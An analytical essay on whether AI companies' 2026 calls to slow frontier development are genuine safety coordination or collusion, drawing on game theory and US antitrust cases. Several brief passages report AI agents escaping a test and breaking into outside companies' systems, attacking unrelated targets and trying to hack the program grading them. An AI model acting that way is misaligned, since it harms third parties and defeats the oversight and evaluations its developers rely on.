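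Asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption is more worrying than asking for either alone. Colluding companies need to keep newcomers out, which regulation might do, and an exemption would remove much of the legal risk. The administration also called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The article describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption from both Congress and federal regulators, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Whether Ferguson's suspicion is justified depends largely on which description is right.

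The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece by the regulatory adviser Eric Miller, makes a similar argument. It appeared in July and concerns the regulation Amodei proposed in June, not his September call to slow down. Miller objects to letting the government block models that fail independent safety tests, because he thinks only rich companies could afford the testing. He also thinks complicated compliance rules would be too much for a ten-person start-up, and compares Anthropic to a drug company that designs the approval process for generic drugs. He further argues that limits on chip exports to China pushed the country into building its own chip industry. This objection fits the self-interest theory badly, because even if it shows the limits are bad policy, it doesn't show how Anthropic would profit from them.

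Amodei answered the general charge on X in August, writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow the frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. His example was SB 53, a California law that exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He also said that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain only the very best models and leave other developers free to catch up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers".

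This answers Miller's point about start-ups well, because rules that don't apply to a ten-person company can't crush it. It is less convincing about larger challengers. In the same post, Amodei supported testing open-weights models (which anyone can download and run) as they approach the frontier. Those models are a bigger commercial threat to Anthropic than most start-ups. He might be right that they need testing, but the exemption for small companies doesn't show that his proposals would help every kind of competitor.

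Amodei's defense also works only for the version of pacing he described in August. The September essay's limits on the *rate* of progress would favor the leader if they applied to every developer, so readers still need to know which developers the limits would cover.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, an economist who worked at the FTC, named the next explanation "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Some American towns and states banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers also supported the laws, because they gained customers while their legal competitors were closed. The two groups didn't need to meet or agree on anything.

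The theory predicts that commercial supporters will care most about the form of a rule. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described how environmentalists and eastern US producers of high-sulfur coal both backed a rule requiring new power plants to install devices that clean their exhaust. Plants could have cut pollution by burning cleaner western coal, but the rule removed much of their reason to switch.

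For AI, the Baptists would be researchers who signed the July letter out of alarm, and the bootleggers would be executives who expected to profit from it. One person can have both motives. Karpf believes Amodei means what he says, but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

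The share sale is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that Anthropic can do more to move other companies toward safer practices when it is ahead. Someone who sincerely believed that would want to raise as much money as possible. The belief is convenient for a chief executive, but it gives Amodei a reason to sell shares even if he is sincere, so the sale doesn't show whether he is.

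Karpf's criticism of the plan's details is stronger. Amodei compared the evaluators inside Anthropic to the supervisors that some governments place inside banks. Karpf objected that bank supervisors have the threat of government penalties behind them. Without that threat, he thought, the evaluators would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He pointed out that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators paid much less would be tempted to apply.

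In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) proposed holding AI companies liable when their products hack websites, with penalties severe enough to make them slow down. Amodei partly agreed in his November essay. He called for a law requiring embedded evaluators, so that a company couldn't simply remove them. He also wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees.

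Hanley and Rao called the request for an exemption a ruse, but they were objecting to the legal protection, not to safety talks. OpenAI's Altman gave them some support by saying the work could begin without an exemption. His statement also makes it harder to claim that every company was using safety mainly to get one.

A rule that fits Yandle's story may be good or bad. A ban on Sunday liquor sales may reduce drunkenness even while it enriches bootleggers, and nearly every effective safety rule will help some company that finds it easier to follow than its rivals do.

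### Warnings as advertising

A company that warns its product might take over the internet is also telling buyers that the product is extremely capable. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls existential risk Anthropic's marketing department and says the word "frontier" "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". He found it suspicious that, within days of each other in September, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, Anthropic published a report on criminals misusing its models, and Amodei's essay appeared.

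In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Paul Barrett (2026) advises against taking the chief executives' warnings at face value and calls them misdirection. He thinks Altman and Amodei talk as if they were passive witnesses to an inevitable danger that somebody else should prevent.

Amodei admits part of the commercial benefit. His November essay says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, so a reputation for safety helps it hire. When new hires accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz worries that applicants may praise a practice to get the job, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters. In either case, Anthropic has a reason to sound careful that is unrelated to slowing down.

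Self-interest is a less clear explanation when the audience is investors. A warning might reassure them that the company takes its risks seriously, and it also supports the claim that AI is powerful enough to justify an enormous valuation. But prospective shareholders could read in the September essay that the company wanted its main product to improve more slowly, at a time when most of its revenue came from models less than six months old. Someone writing only to promote the company would probably have left that out.

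Advertising is an even weaker explanation for what Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, said, because he no longer stood to benefit from Anthropic's marketing. He said that those who make AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within ten years. People who resign can have other motives, such as attention or a grievance, and Coxon's report of his colleagues' beliefs doesn't prove those beliefs right. Still, his account makes it unlikely that executives invented the fear to attract customers.

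Economists put more trust in signals that would hurt a liar more than an honest person. Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it appears to. A sacrifice the company would have had to make anyway is weak evidence of its motives.

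### A slowdown that suits the company anyway

A company that can't get enough chips may have to slow down whether or not it wants to. If it calls the delay a safety measure, it gets credit for something it couldn't avoid. Similarly, a company that is ahead can pause while its rivals are still catching up and present the pause as responsible. Neither company needs anyone else to cooperate, and each will probably lose interest in slowing down once it gets more chips or loses its lead.

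Anthropic fits the first half of this explanation, since it was short of computing power during the summer. But it responded by renting chips at high prices, which would be odd for a company looking for an excuse to slow down. This doesn't rule the explanation out, because Anthropic may have needed the chips mainly to serve customers.

Delay is also expensive. In an analysis that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, the policy writer Dean Ball explained that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months, before competitors match it and margins shrink. "Every week of delay is eating into the narrow window" for doing so, he wrote. Ball was worried about government restrictions on releasing models, but his point also counts strongly against the idea that a company would delay alone for profit. It counts less strongly against a joint slowdown, because the window would last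 longer if competitors were late too.

Anthropic's call for all AI companies to slow down doesn't look much like an excuse for its own delays. A company making excuses would announce that it was slowing down on principle, and wouldn't need its rivals to do the same.

### Getting ahead of the blame

A company that has publicly asked for rules can say after a disaster that it tried. If the government refused, it takes some of the blame. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), one of the first objections to the July letter was that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that companies could in theory stop themselves. The usual answer is that one company stopping alone would achieve little, but that doesn't explain why it couldn't slow down somewhat.

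OpenAI's timing fits particularly well with the idea that talk of pacing distracts from bad news. The company disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and eight days later Altman was at the Capitol calling the employees' letter "very important". When reporters asked whether the attack had come up, he answered "not really", according to notes quoted by Mowshowitz. This is only weak evidence that pacing distracted anyone, since the politicians may have had other priorities.

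Companies also had reason to prefer planned rules to sudden ones. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by mid-July, fears about cyberattacks had twice led the administration to improvise rules, first for Anthropic's models and then for OpenAI's. A chief executive who expects the next emergency order to apply to his own product might well ask for a predictable process instead.

Public warnings are a risky legal strategy, though. If a model later causes harm, injured people can use the warnings to show that the company knew of the danger. The pacing essay also led to an antitrust suit against Anthropic within a week. A company mainly interested in protection would probably at least ask for immunity in return for following new rules. Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, which would protect some conversations between rivals, but he opposed using AI regulation to weaken liability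 for harm and wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws.

### Why an interest in a claim doesn't make it false

Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that AI development has become seriously dangerous, and then a developer says that it has. If the developer would say so 90% of the time when the danger was real and only 9% when it wasn't, your estimate should rise to 71%. Now a critic convinces you that the warning is so profitable that the developer would make it 90% of the time either way. Your estimate should go back to 20%, because the critic has given you a reason to ignore the warning but no evidence that AI is safe.

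Judging such a call then requires evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. The best example from that summer is the Hugging Face attack, which affected another company's systems and which the research group METR investigated. Amodei describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them. He also acknowledges similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. None of this depends on whether pacing would be profitable. But his forecast of what a more capable swarm could soon do rests on his judgment, so his commercial interest is a good reason to want other experts' estimates.

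The incident also gives an innocent explanation for the timing of the September essay, though not for Anthropic's offer in June, which came before the incident. Evidence of danger doesn't show that the companies have chosen the right remedy. Karpf also wants AI development to slow down, but he wants the pace set by a government that can punish the companies.

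## What would real safety coordination look like, and why does it resemble collusion?

The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios. Altman said the incident also forced OpenAI to pause its own training, but the victims had no say in how OpenAI tested its models. The safety argument for slowing down is mostly about harm like this, which a developer causes to other people.

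Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies tend to invest too little in preventing harm to people who aren't their customers. A carmaker that sells cars with bad brakes loses customers once drivers find out, but the pedestrians it endangers can't punish it by choosing another brand. Lawsuits can make a company pay for harming outsiders, though only up to what it owns. If a developer worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, others would bear at least nine tenths of the loss.

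Competition makes this worse when safety work takes time, because a careful company may lose the market to a hasty one. Askell and colleagues compared the problem to a price war, in which companies would also be better off if they all held back. But customers benefit from a price war, while a race to skip safety tests can hurt everybody. Such races aren't inevitable. Drug companies also profit from being first but don't generally skimp on safety, which Askell and colleagues attribute to regulation, lawsuits and customers making failures expensive. Askell and her two co-authors all worked at OpenAI when they made this early case for cooperation between AI companies.

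Competition can also improve safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Competition generally led those businesses to spend more on safety than would have maximized the industry's profit. The supplier could spend too little, because it didn't collect the full value of making its model safer. An agreement to compete less on safety that customers can see and pay for might therefore make products more dangerous. The case for coordination is strongest for dangers that customers don't pay to avoid.

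### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

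Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

**s = μ/(en)**,

or at s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With four teams, the risk is 75%.

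The teams take these risks even though a disaster would make them lose everything they hoped to win. The model doesn't include outsiders, so the teams would choose the same safety level even if a disaster also hurt billions of other people.

The teams become more reckless when they know more about one another. If everyone can see everyone's capability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the risk with four teams rises from 75% to 80%. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share technology or agree on common aims. In the example without information, merging four teams into two, or halving the enmity between four, would cut the risk from 75% to 50%. Competition authorities would find this advice alarming because they expect collusion in markets with a few friendly sellers.

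### Two games with the same choices

Collusion and safety coordination can both consist of rivals choosing Slow over Fast. The table shows two invented games in which two companies face that choice, with amounts in billions of dollars. The harm includes only what each company counts as its own, such as lawsuits, lost business and whatever its leaders would pay to avoid causing a disaster.

| Outcome | Collusion game: profit | Safety game: profit | Safety game: harm counted | Safety game: result |
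|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Fast | 2 each | 4 each | 5 each | −1 each |
| Both Slow | 4 each | 3 each | None | 3 each |
| One Fast, one Slow | 6 for Fast, 0 for Slow | 6 for Fast, 0 for Slow | 4 each | 2 for Fast, −4 for Slow |

In the collusion game, a company earns more by going Fast whatever its rival does. It earns 6 instead of 4 if the rival goes Slow, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival goes Fast. Trust doesn't help, because a company that is certain its rival will go Slow still earns more by cheating. The companies need a threat, such as Friedman's rule, under which one defection brings back racing forever. With a discount factor of d, going Slow is then worth 4/(1 − d) and cheating is worth 6 + 2d/(1 − d), so restraint holds only if d is at least 0.5.

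In the safety game, companies that looked only at profit wouldn't want a slowdown even if they could enforce one, because each earns 4 when both go Fast and 3 when both go Slow. When companies also count the harm, one facing a Slow rival gets 3 by going Slow and 2 by going Fast, so it has no reason to cheat. If its rival goes Fast, it loses 4 by going Slow and only 1 by going Fast, so it goes Fast too. Either outcome, with both companies Slow or both Fast, is therefore stable without any threat.

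Which of these happens depends on how much each company trusts the other. A company that thinks its rival will go Slow with probability p expects a payoff of 3p − 4(1 − p) from going Slow and 2p − (1 − p) from going Fast, so Slow is better only if p is above 0.75. Two companies that would both prefer that they both go Slow can still end up racing if each is only 70% sure the other will go Slow.

A joint slowdown raises combined profit from 4 to 8 in the collusion game and lowers it from 8 to 6 in the safety game. This is the basic difference between the two games. The need for punishment is a less reliable way to tell them apart, since the safety game works without threats because the companies take so much of the harm into account. The next table shows what happens if they take less of it into account.

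| Share of the harm counted | Both Fast | Both Slow | Lone Fast company | Its Slow rival | What a joint slowdown needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 | Trust |
| Half | 1.5 | 3 | 4 | −2 | A threat of punishment |
| A tenth | 3.5 | 3 | 5.6 | −0.4 | Outside pressure, since neither company wants it |

Companies that take into account between a fifth and three quarters of the harm prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each would still cheat if it could get away with it. Companies that take half of the harm into account need a discount factor of at least 0.4 to deter cheating. Companies in this range would have to watch and threaten each other much as colluding companies do, even though slowing down costs them money.

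### Which game are the AI companies playing?

In July, Axios described the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, like the collusion game, in which each side is better off racing whatever the other does. Several writers on races between countries disagree. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the safety game.

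Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found that either description can be right, depending mainly on how bad each country thinks a catastrophe would be. In their model, two countries choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they think a catastrophe would do little harm compared with the value of the prize, and both pause if they think the harm would be great enough. At levels of harm between these, they may face a trust dilemma, or the leader may pause while the one behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

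These results may not apply to companies. A government might count its citizens' deaths as a loss in themselves, while those deaths reduce a company's profit only through lawsuits and lost business. Companies are therefore less likely than countries to be in a trust dilemma, unless the people who run them care about more than profit.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe would hurt all the players, so the risk, however large, cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy, and they race as if it did not exist. Something similar happens in the safety game when the rival is already Fast. Going Fast as well raises a company's own harm only from 4 to 5, so the danger gives it little reason to hold back. If the rival is Slow, the company's choice determines whether there is any harm. Much of this disagreement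 depends on whether a company thinks its restraint would prevent a disaster or just leave someone else to cause it.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, asked whether two companies that care only about profit could slow down without the government's help. Each chooses its speed continuously, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike and end both companies' profits. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own models improve and shrinks at rate β as its rival's do. If disaster strikes at a constant rate λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, there are three possibilities:

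- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace, because the danger is smaller than what they gain by racing together.
- If λ is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a company would gain by slowing down even against a rival that kept racing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Profit-seeking companies can therefore pace themselves if they are frightened enough for their own future. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance together.

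Fudenberg and Koh also found that secrecy makes pacing harder. If models stay hidden until release, a company can build a lead before its rival responds. They suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten that delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's progress, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react afterward. Telling rivals about each other's progress is more likely to help if they have a slowdown to protect than if they are racing.

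### A pause triggered by a failed test

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a more detailed scheme than anything the AI companies' leaders put forward in 2026. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or designing biological weapons. If a model failed, its developer would stop training it and wouldn't release it. Once notified, other developers would stop work on similar models. All of them would restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. Investigators would then look for the cause, the developers would add safeguards, and work would resume once the model met a safety threshold.

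Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ mainly in who runs the scheme.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Developers or outsiders | An outside auditor | One auditor for all developers | An outside auditor |
| Who checks that developers pause | Nobody formally, though employees may blow the whistle | The other developers | The auditor | A regulator |
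| How rivals find out | From published results | From the developer | From the auditor | From the regulator |
| What happens to a cheat | Bad publicity | It pays a penalty set by contract | It breaks its contract with the auditor | It pays a fine |
| Who ends the pause | Each developer for itself | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

They liked voluntary pausing least, because a developer could ignore public pressure when a lot of money was at stake. Under a pausing agreement, a developer could pay the penalty and carry on. They thought a mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would work and what companies might accept, and that the law should eventually require pauses. Felstead, a researcher on AI and competition law, thinks a formal agreement between rivals carries much more legal risk than voluntary pausing, and that a legal requirement would largely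 remove that risk.

One advantage of a pause triggered by a test over a permanent speed limit is that outsiders can ask to see the failed test. But Alaga and Schuett did not settle how dangerous a result must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be to fall under it. If "similar" meant any large language model, one failure could stop the whole industry. If it meant only near copies, rivals could avoid most pauses by changing their designs a little. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts agreed that laboratories should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but those experts could still disagree about whether any particular model meets that standard.

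### The same tools serve both purposes

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause work could also prove that rivals have made an anticompetitive agreement.

| Feature | Use in a safety pact | Use in a cartel |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed limit | Tells developers how slow is slow enough | Settles how much each member holds back |
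| Monitoring | Finds secret training runs | Finds secret price cuts |
| Notice to rivals | Stops others from building the same danger | Tells others when to hold back |
| Penalties | Make it costly to race alone | Make it costly to compete |
| A joint restart | Keeps anyone from resuming too early | Keeps anyone from getting a head start |

Safety coordination and collusion use the same tools because, in both games, a company that goes Slow does worst if its rival goes Fast, so it wants proof that the rival is holding back too. An inspector can check whether a company is training a new model without knowing why the other companies want the check.

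Penalties also encourage companies to go Slow in both games, so a penalty clause alone doesn't show which game they are playing. In the safety game, a penalty of 1 for going Fast lowers the trust each company needs from 75% to 50%. In the collusion game, any penalty above 2 makes Slow the better choice whatever the rival does.

Cartels can also hire outsiders to police their agreements. In 2003 the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, for helping chemical companies run a cartel in organic peroxides. Its services included collecting the members' sales figures and working out who had strayed from the agreed market shares. A safety auditor would look at different things, but hiring one wouldn't by itself rule out collusion.

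Promises can be just as ambiguous. In its charter, OpenAI warns against "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). OpenAI also pledged in 2018 that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". This promise may be unusually generous, but with it OpenAI also offered to leave the market to a rival.

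The resemblance to collusion has limits. Askell and colleagues define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of safety work, and point out that companies can do this while still competing to build better models. Safety coordination looks most like collusion when the danger comes from the speed of progress itself, because companies then have to limit the progress they compete on.

### When slowing is both safer and more profitable

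The same companies can have both motives. Suppose they earn the profits in the collusion game and also suffer the harm in the safety game. Each company then gets 4 if both go Slow and −3 if both go Fast. If only one goes Fast, it gets 2 and its rival gets −4. Both going Slow is now stable without threats, and a company needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will go Slow, compared with three quarters in the safety game. Mixed motives can therefore make a slowdown easier to reach than concern about safety alone.

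If these companies slowed down, their combined profit would double and the danger would disappear. Either profit or fear alone might be enough to make them do it. To learn which motive mattered, an observer would need evidence from a situation where the two favor different choices.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a case where the motives overlap almost completely. Three laboratories are moving from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If they follow a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. These figures aren't forecasts, because the 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance under racing is 25% instead,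 the rule lowers it to about 4%.

Gan defined the common rule as the one that maximizes the laboratories' expected joint payoff, so a perfectly run cartel would choose it too. That pace is not necessarily best for everyone, because the payoff leaves out what customers gain from better AI, which might justify going faster, and what outsiders lose in a catastrophe, which might justify going slower still.

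In this model, the laboratories race because each ignores the damage a catastrophe would do to the others and because each hopes to win the market from them. Depending on which reason Gan removed first, the contest for the market accounted for between 39% and 91% of the extra risk from racing in the 75% scenario. An agreement that reduced the danger might therefore have to weaken the contest that competition law normally protects. If one laboratory alone slowed to the common pace, its rivals would slow part of the way, and the risk would fall only from 75% to 57%.

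Gan also found that laboratories could reach the common pace without agreeing on speed. If every laboratory immediately published all its findings about how to make models more capable, none could get ahead, and each would choose to slow down. This would remove the reward for being first, as the American carmakers' patent-sharing did, but anyone outside the group could use the published findings to catch up.

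The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slow down for profit, but they don't have to take anything from customers. They profit by staying in business, which their customers may want too. A cartel typically profits by giving customers less for their money. A real slowdown could raise profits in both ways, and the companies might not know how much of their gain came from each.

Even a well-designed scheme could serve both safety and competitive motives. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that a lagging developer might do the same to catch up. They hope that openness about the tests and protection for whistleblowers would discourage this. But a developer could also benefit from an honest pause, because a genuine test failure would stop its competitors too.

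## Where does the law draw the line, and how does the lawsuit against the AI companies fare?

American law treats a slowdown differently depending on whether the companies agreed to it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, bans every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Each of these takes at least two parties, so a company that decides alone to slow down doesn't break section 1, whatever its reason and however much its customers lose. If it agrees with rivals, its executives can face up to ten years in prison, though prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for price fixing and similar schemes. Customers can also sue for three times what they lost.

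### Acting alike is lawful

In 1949 the Crest, a new cinema in suburban Baltimore, wanted to show films on release. All the major distributors refused and kept supplying new films only to big downtown cinemas. The Crest's owners sued, arguing that the distributors must have conspired. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court let a jury's verdict for the distributors stand. Each distributor had its own reason to refuse, since downtown cinemas drew bigger audiences, and the Court said it had never treated parallel behavior as conclusive proof of agreement.

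Conscious parallelism is the legal term for rivals knowingly acting alike without agreeing to. It is lawful even if each firm acts this way because it has noticed that restraint is profitable. In *Brooke Group* (1993), a case about a price war in cheap cigarettes, the Supreme Court described how a few large firms might share monopoly power just by recognizing their common interests, and called this "not in itself unlawful". The firms in Friedman's model therefore don't break the law, since they hold back only because each fears how the others would respond.

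Donald Turner, who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the usual defense of this rule in 1962. He argued that a judge can order firms to stop meeting, but can't sensibly order a firm to ignore its rivals when it sets prices. Ordering an AI developer to improve its models faster would be at least as awkward. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that firms can agree without speaking, because one firm makes an offer by holding back and the others accept by doing the same.

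Posner later became a judge and applied the prevailing rule. In 2015 he ruled for four mobile phone companies whose customers accused them of fixing the price of text messages, even though a T-Mobile executive had called a price increase "colusive" [sic] in an email. The email wasn't enough, because the executive could have meant tacit collusion, which is lawful.

### How courts infer an agreement

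Conspirators seldom put their agreement in writing, so plaintiffs usually have to prove it from circumstantial evidence. The most useful precedent for anyone suing the AI companies is *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). In 1934 the manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they stop supplying their best films to cinemas that charged less than 25 cents or showed double features. He put all eight names on every letter, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same demand. The distributors largely complied. Any one of them would have lost business by complying alone, but all of them could gain if they all complied.

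The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors even though nobody produced evidence that they had discussed the letter with each other. It was enough that they had taken part "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited". An open letter can therefore start a conspiracy if the recipients do what it asks.

Later cases made agreements harder to prove. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to sell at a loss and drive them out of the market. The Court doubted that anyone would lose money for so long in the hope of a monopoly that might never come. It held that, to get to trial, plaintiffs need evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the defendants acted independently. If the supposed conspiracy makes no economic sense, they need stronger evidence.

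*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) raised the standard a complaint must meet for a case to proceed. Telephone customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Court held that the customers had to state facts that made an agreement plausible before they could get discovery, the stage when each side must hand over internal documents. Each company had good reasons of its own to stay in its territory, so describing parallel conduct and calling it a conspiracy was not enough.

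The customers in *Twombly* also quoted a phone company's chief executive, who had said that competing in a rival's territory might be a way to "turn a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Court noted that a judge could read the whole newspaper article, in which the executive also said that such competition made little business sense. If a complaint quotes Amodei's essay, the judge can likewise read the whole essay.

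The extra facts that plaintiffs need, called plus factors, are evidence beyond parallel conduct that makes an agreement more likely than independent choice. Common examples are private communications, a shared motive, and conduct that would hurt a company if its rivals didn't do the same. Courts don't simply count these factors, and they ruled differently in two suits involving public statements about supply. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers proceed with a claim that four airlines had used public remarks about "capacity discipline" to agree on flying fewer seats. In 2022 the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in the AI case, upheld the dismissal of a suit that relied partly on executives' public statements to accuse Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix of restricting the supply of memory chips.

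The plus factor for conduct that would hurt a company acting alone creates a problem for sincere safety advocates. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that a lab pausing alone would mostly change who the front-runner is, and that Anthropic expected to slow if others verifiably did. If the developers later slowed together, plaintiffs could quote this to show that slowing alone would have been against Anthropic's interest. Having explained why coordination was necessary would therefore make the company harder to defend.

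### Why safety is a weak defense

Once plaintiffs have shown that an agreement existed, the court has to decide whether it restrained trade unreasonably. For most agreements, judges use the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiffs must first show that the agreement harmed competition in a defined market. The defendants can then show that it also benefited competition, and the plaintiffs can answer that the defendants could have achieved those benefits in a less restrictive way.

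Judges skip all this for a few kinds of agreement. Price fixing and limits on output are illegal "per se", or automatically, and companies can't defend them by arguing that they were beneficial. As Felstead points out, a coordinated pause is in form an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. If a court treated that as a limit on output, the companies would lose without being able to raise safety as a defense.

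Courts have also condemned agreements about quality. During a shortage of durum wheat in 1961, American macaroni makers agreed to use a blend of half durum and half cheaper wheat. They said they were protecting the product's reputation. In 1965 a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's finding that they had conspired to hold down the price of durum.

The AI companies would still have respectable arguments for the rule of reason. Felstead takes his description of automatic illegality from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), but the Supreme Court didn't apply that rule in the case. College football teams need some common rules in order to play each other, so the Court weighed the effects of their limit on televised games before striking it down. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), the Court refused to automatically condemn an unusual way of licensing music, because courts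 had too little experience with such arrangements. The companies could argue the same, since no American court has ruled on an agreement about how fast AI may improve.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to deal with *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competitive bidding would tempt engineers to do inferior work, and that badly designed bridges and buildings would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without examining whether it was true, calling it a "frontal assault" on the policy behind the Sherman Act.

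The Court's reasoning applied well outside engineering. Congress had already decided that competition was good for the country, so a defendant could not justify an agreement by proving that competition was dangerous. The Court observed that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all kill people if they are badly made, but said that judges could not protect the public by "conferring monopoly privileges on the manufacturers" and that anyone who wanted an exception had to persuade Congress.

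Amodei's case for pacing is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument. He says developers racing each other will build something dangerous before they know how to control it, so they should agree to slow down. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who never bought the product. That is a good economic distinction, but the engineers could also have argued that an unsafe bridge endangers pedestrians below who never bought their services.

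A better defense would be to argue that the agreement does little to limit competition. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that private safety standards can significantly benefit competition when experts set them through procedures that keep out commercial bias. Developers that agreed on tests each model must pass could still compete to build the best model that passes them. A shared limit on how fast models improve would be harder to defend this way. The European Commission's competition department drew a similar distinction when it let German carmakers agree on minimum quality but not on a maximum.

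### Inviting rivals and lobbying the government

An invitation to collude is not an agreement unless someone accepts it. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, called the president of Braniff, a competitor, and told him to raise his fares by 20%, promising to raise his own the next morning. Braniff's president, who was recording the call, refused. An appeals court let the Justice Department sue for attempted monopolization instead, but only because the two airlines dominated the Dallas–Fort Worth airport.

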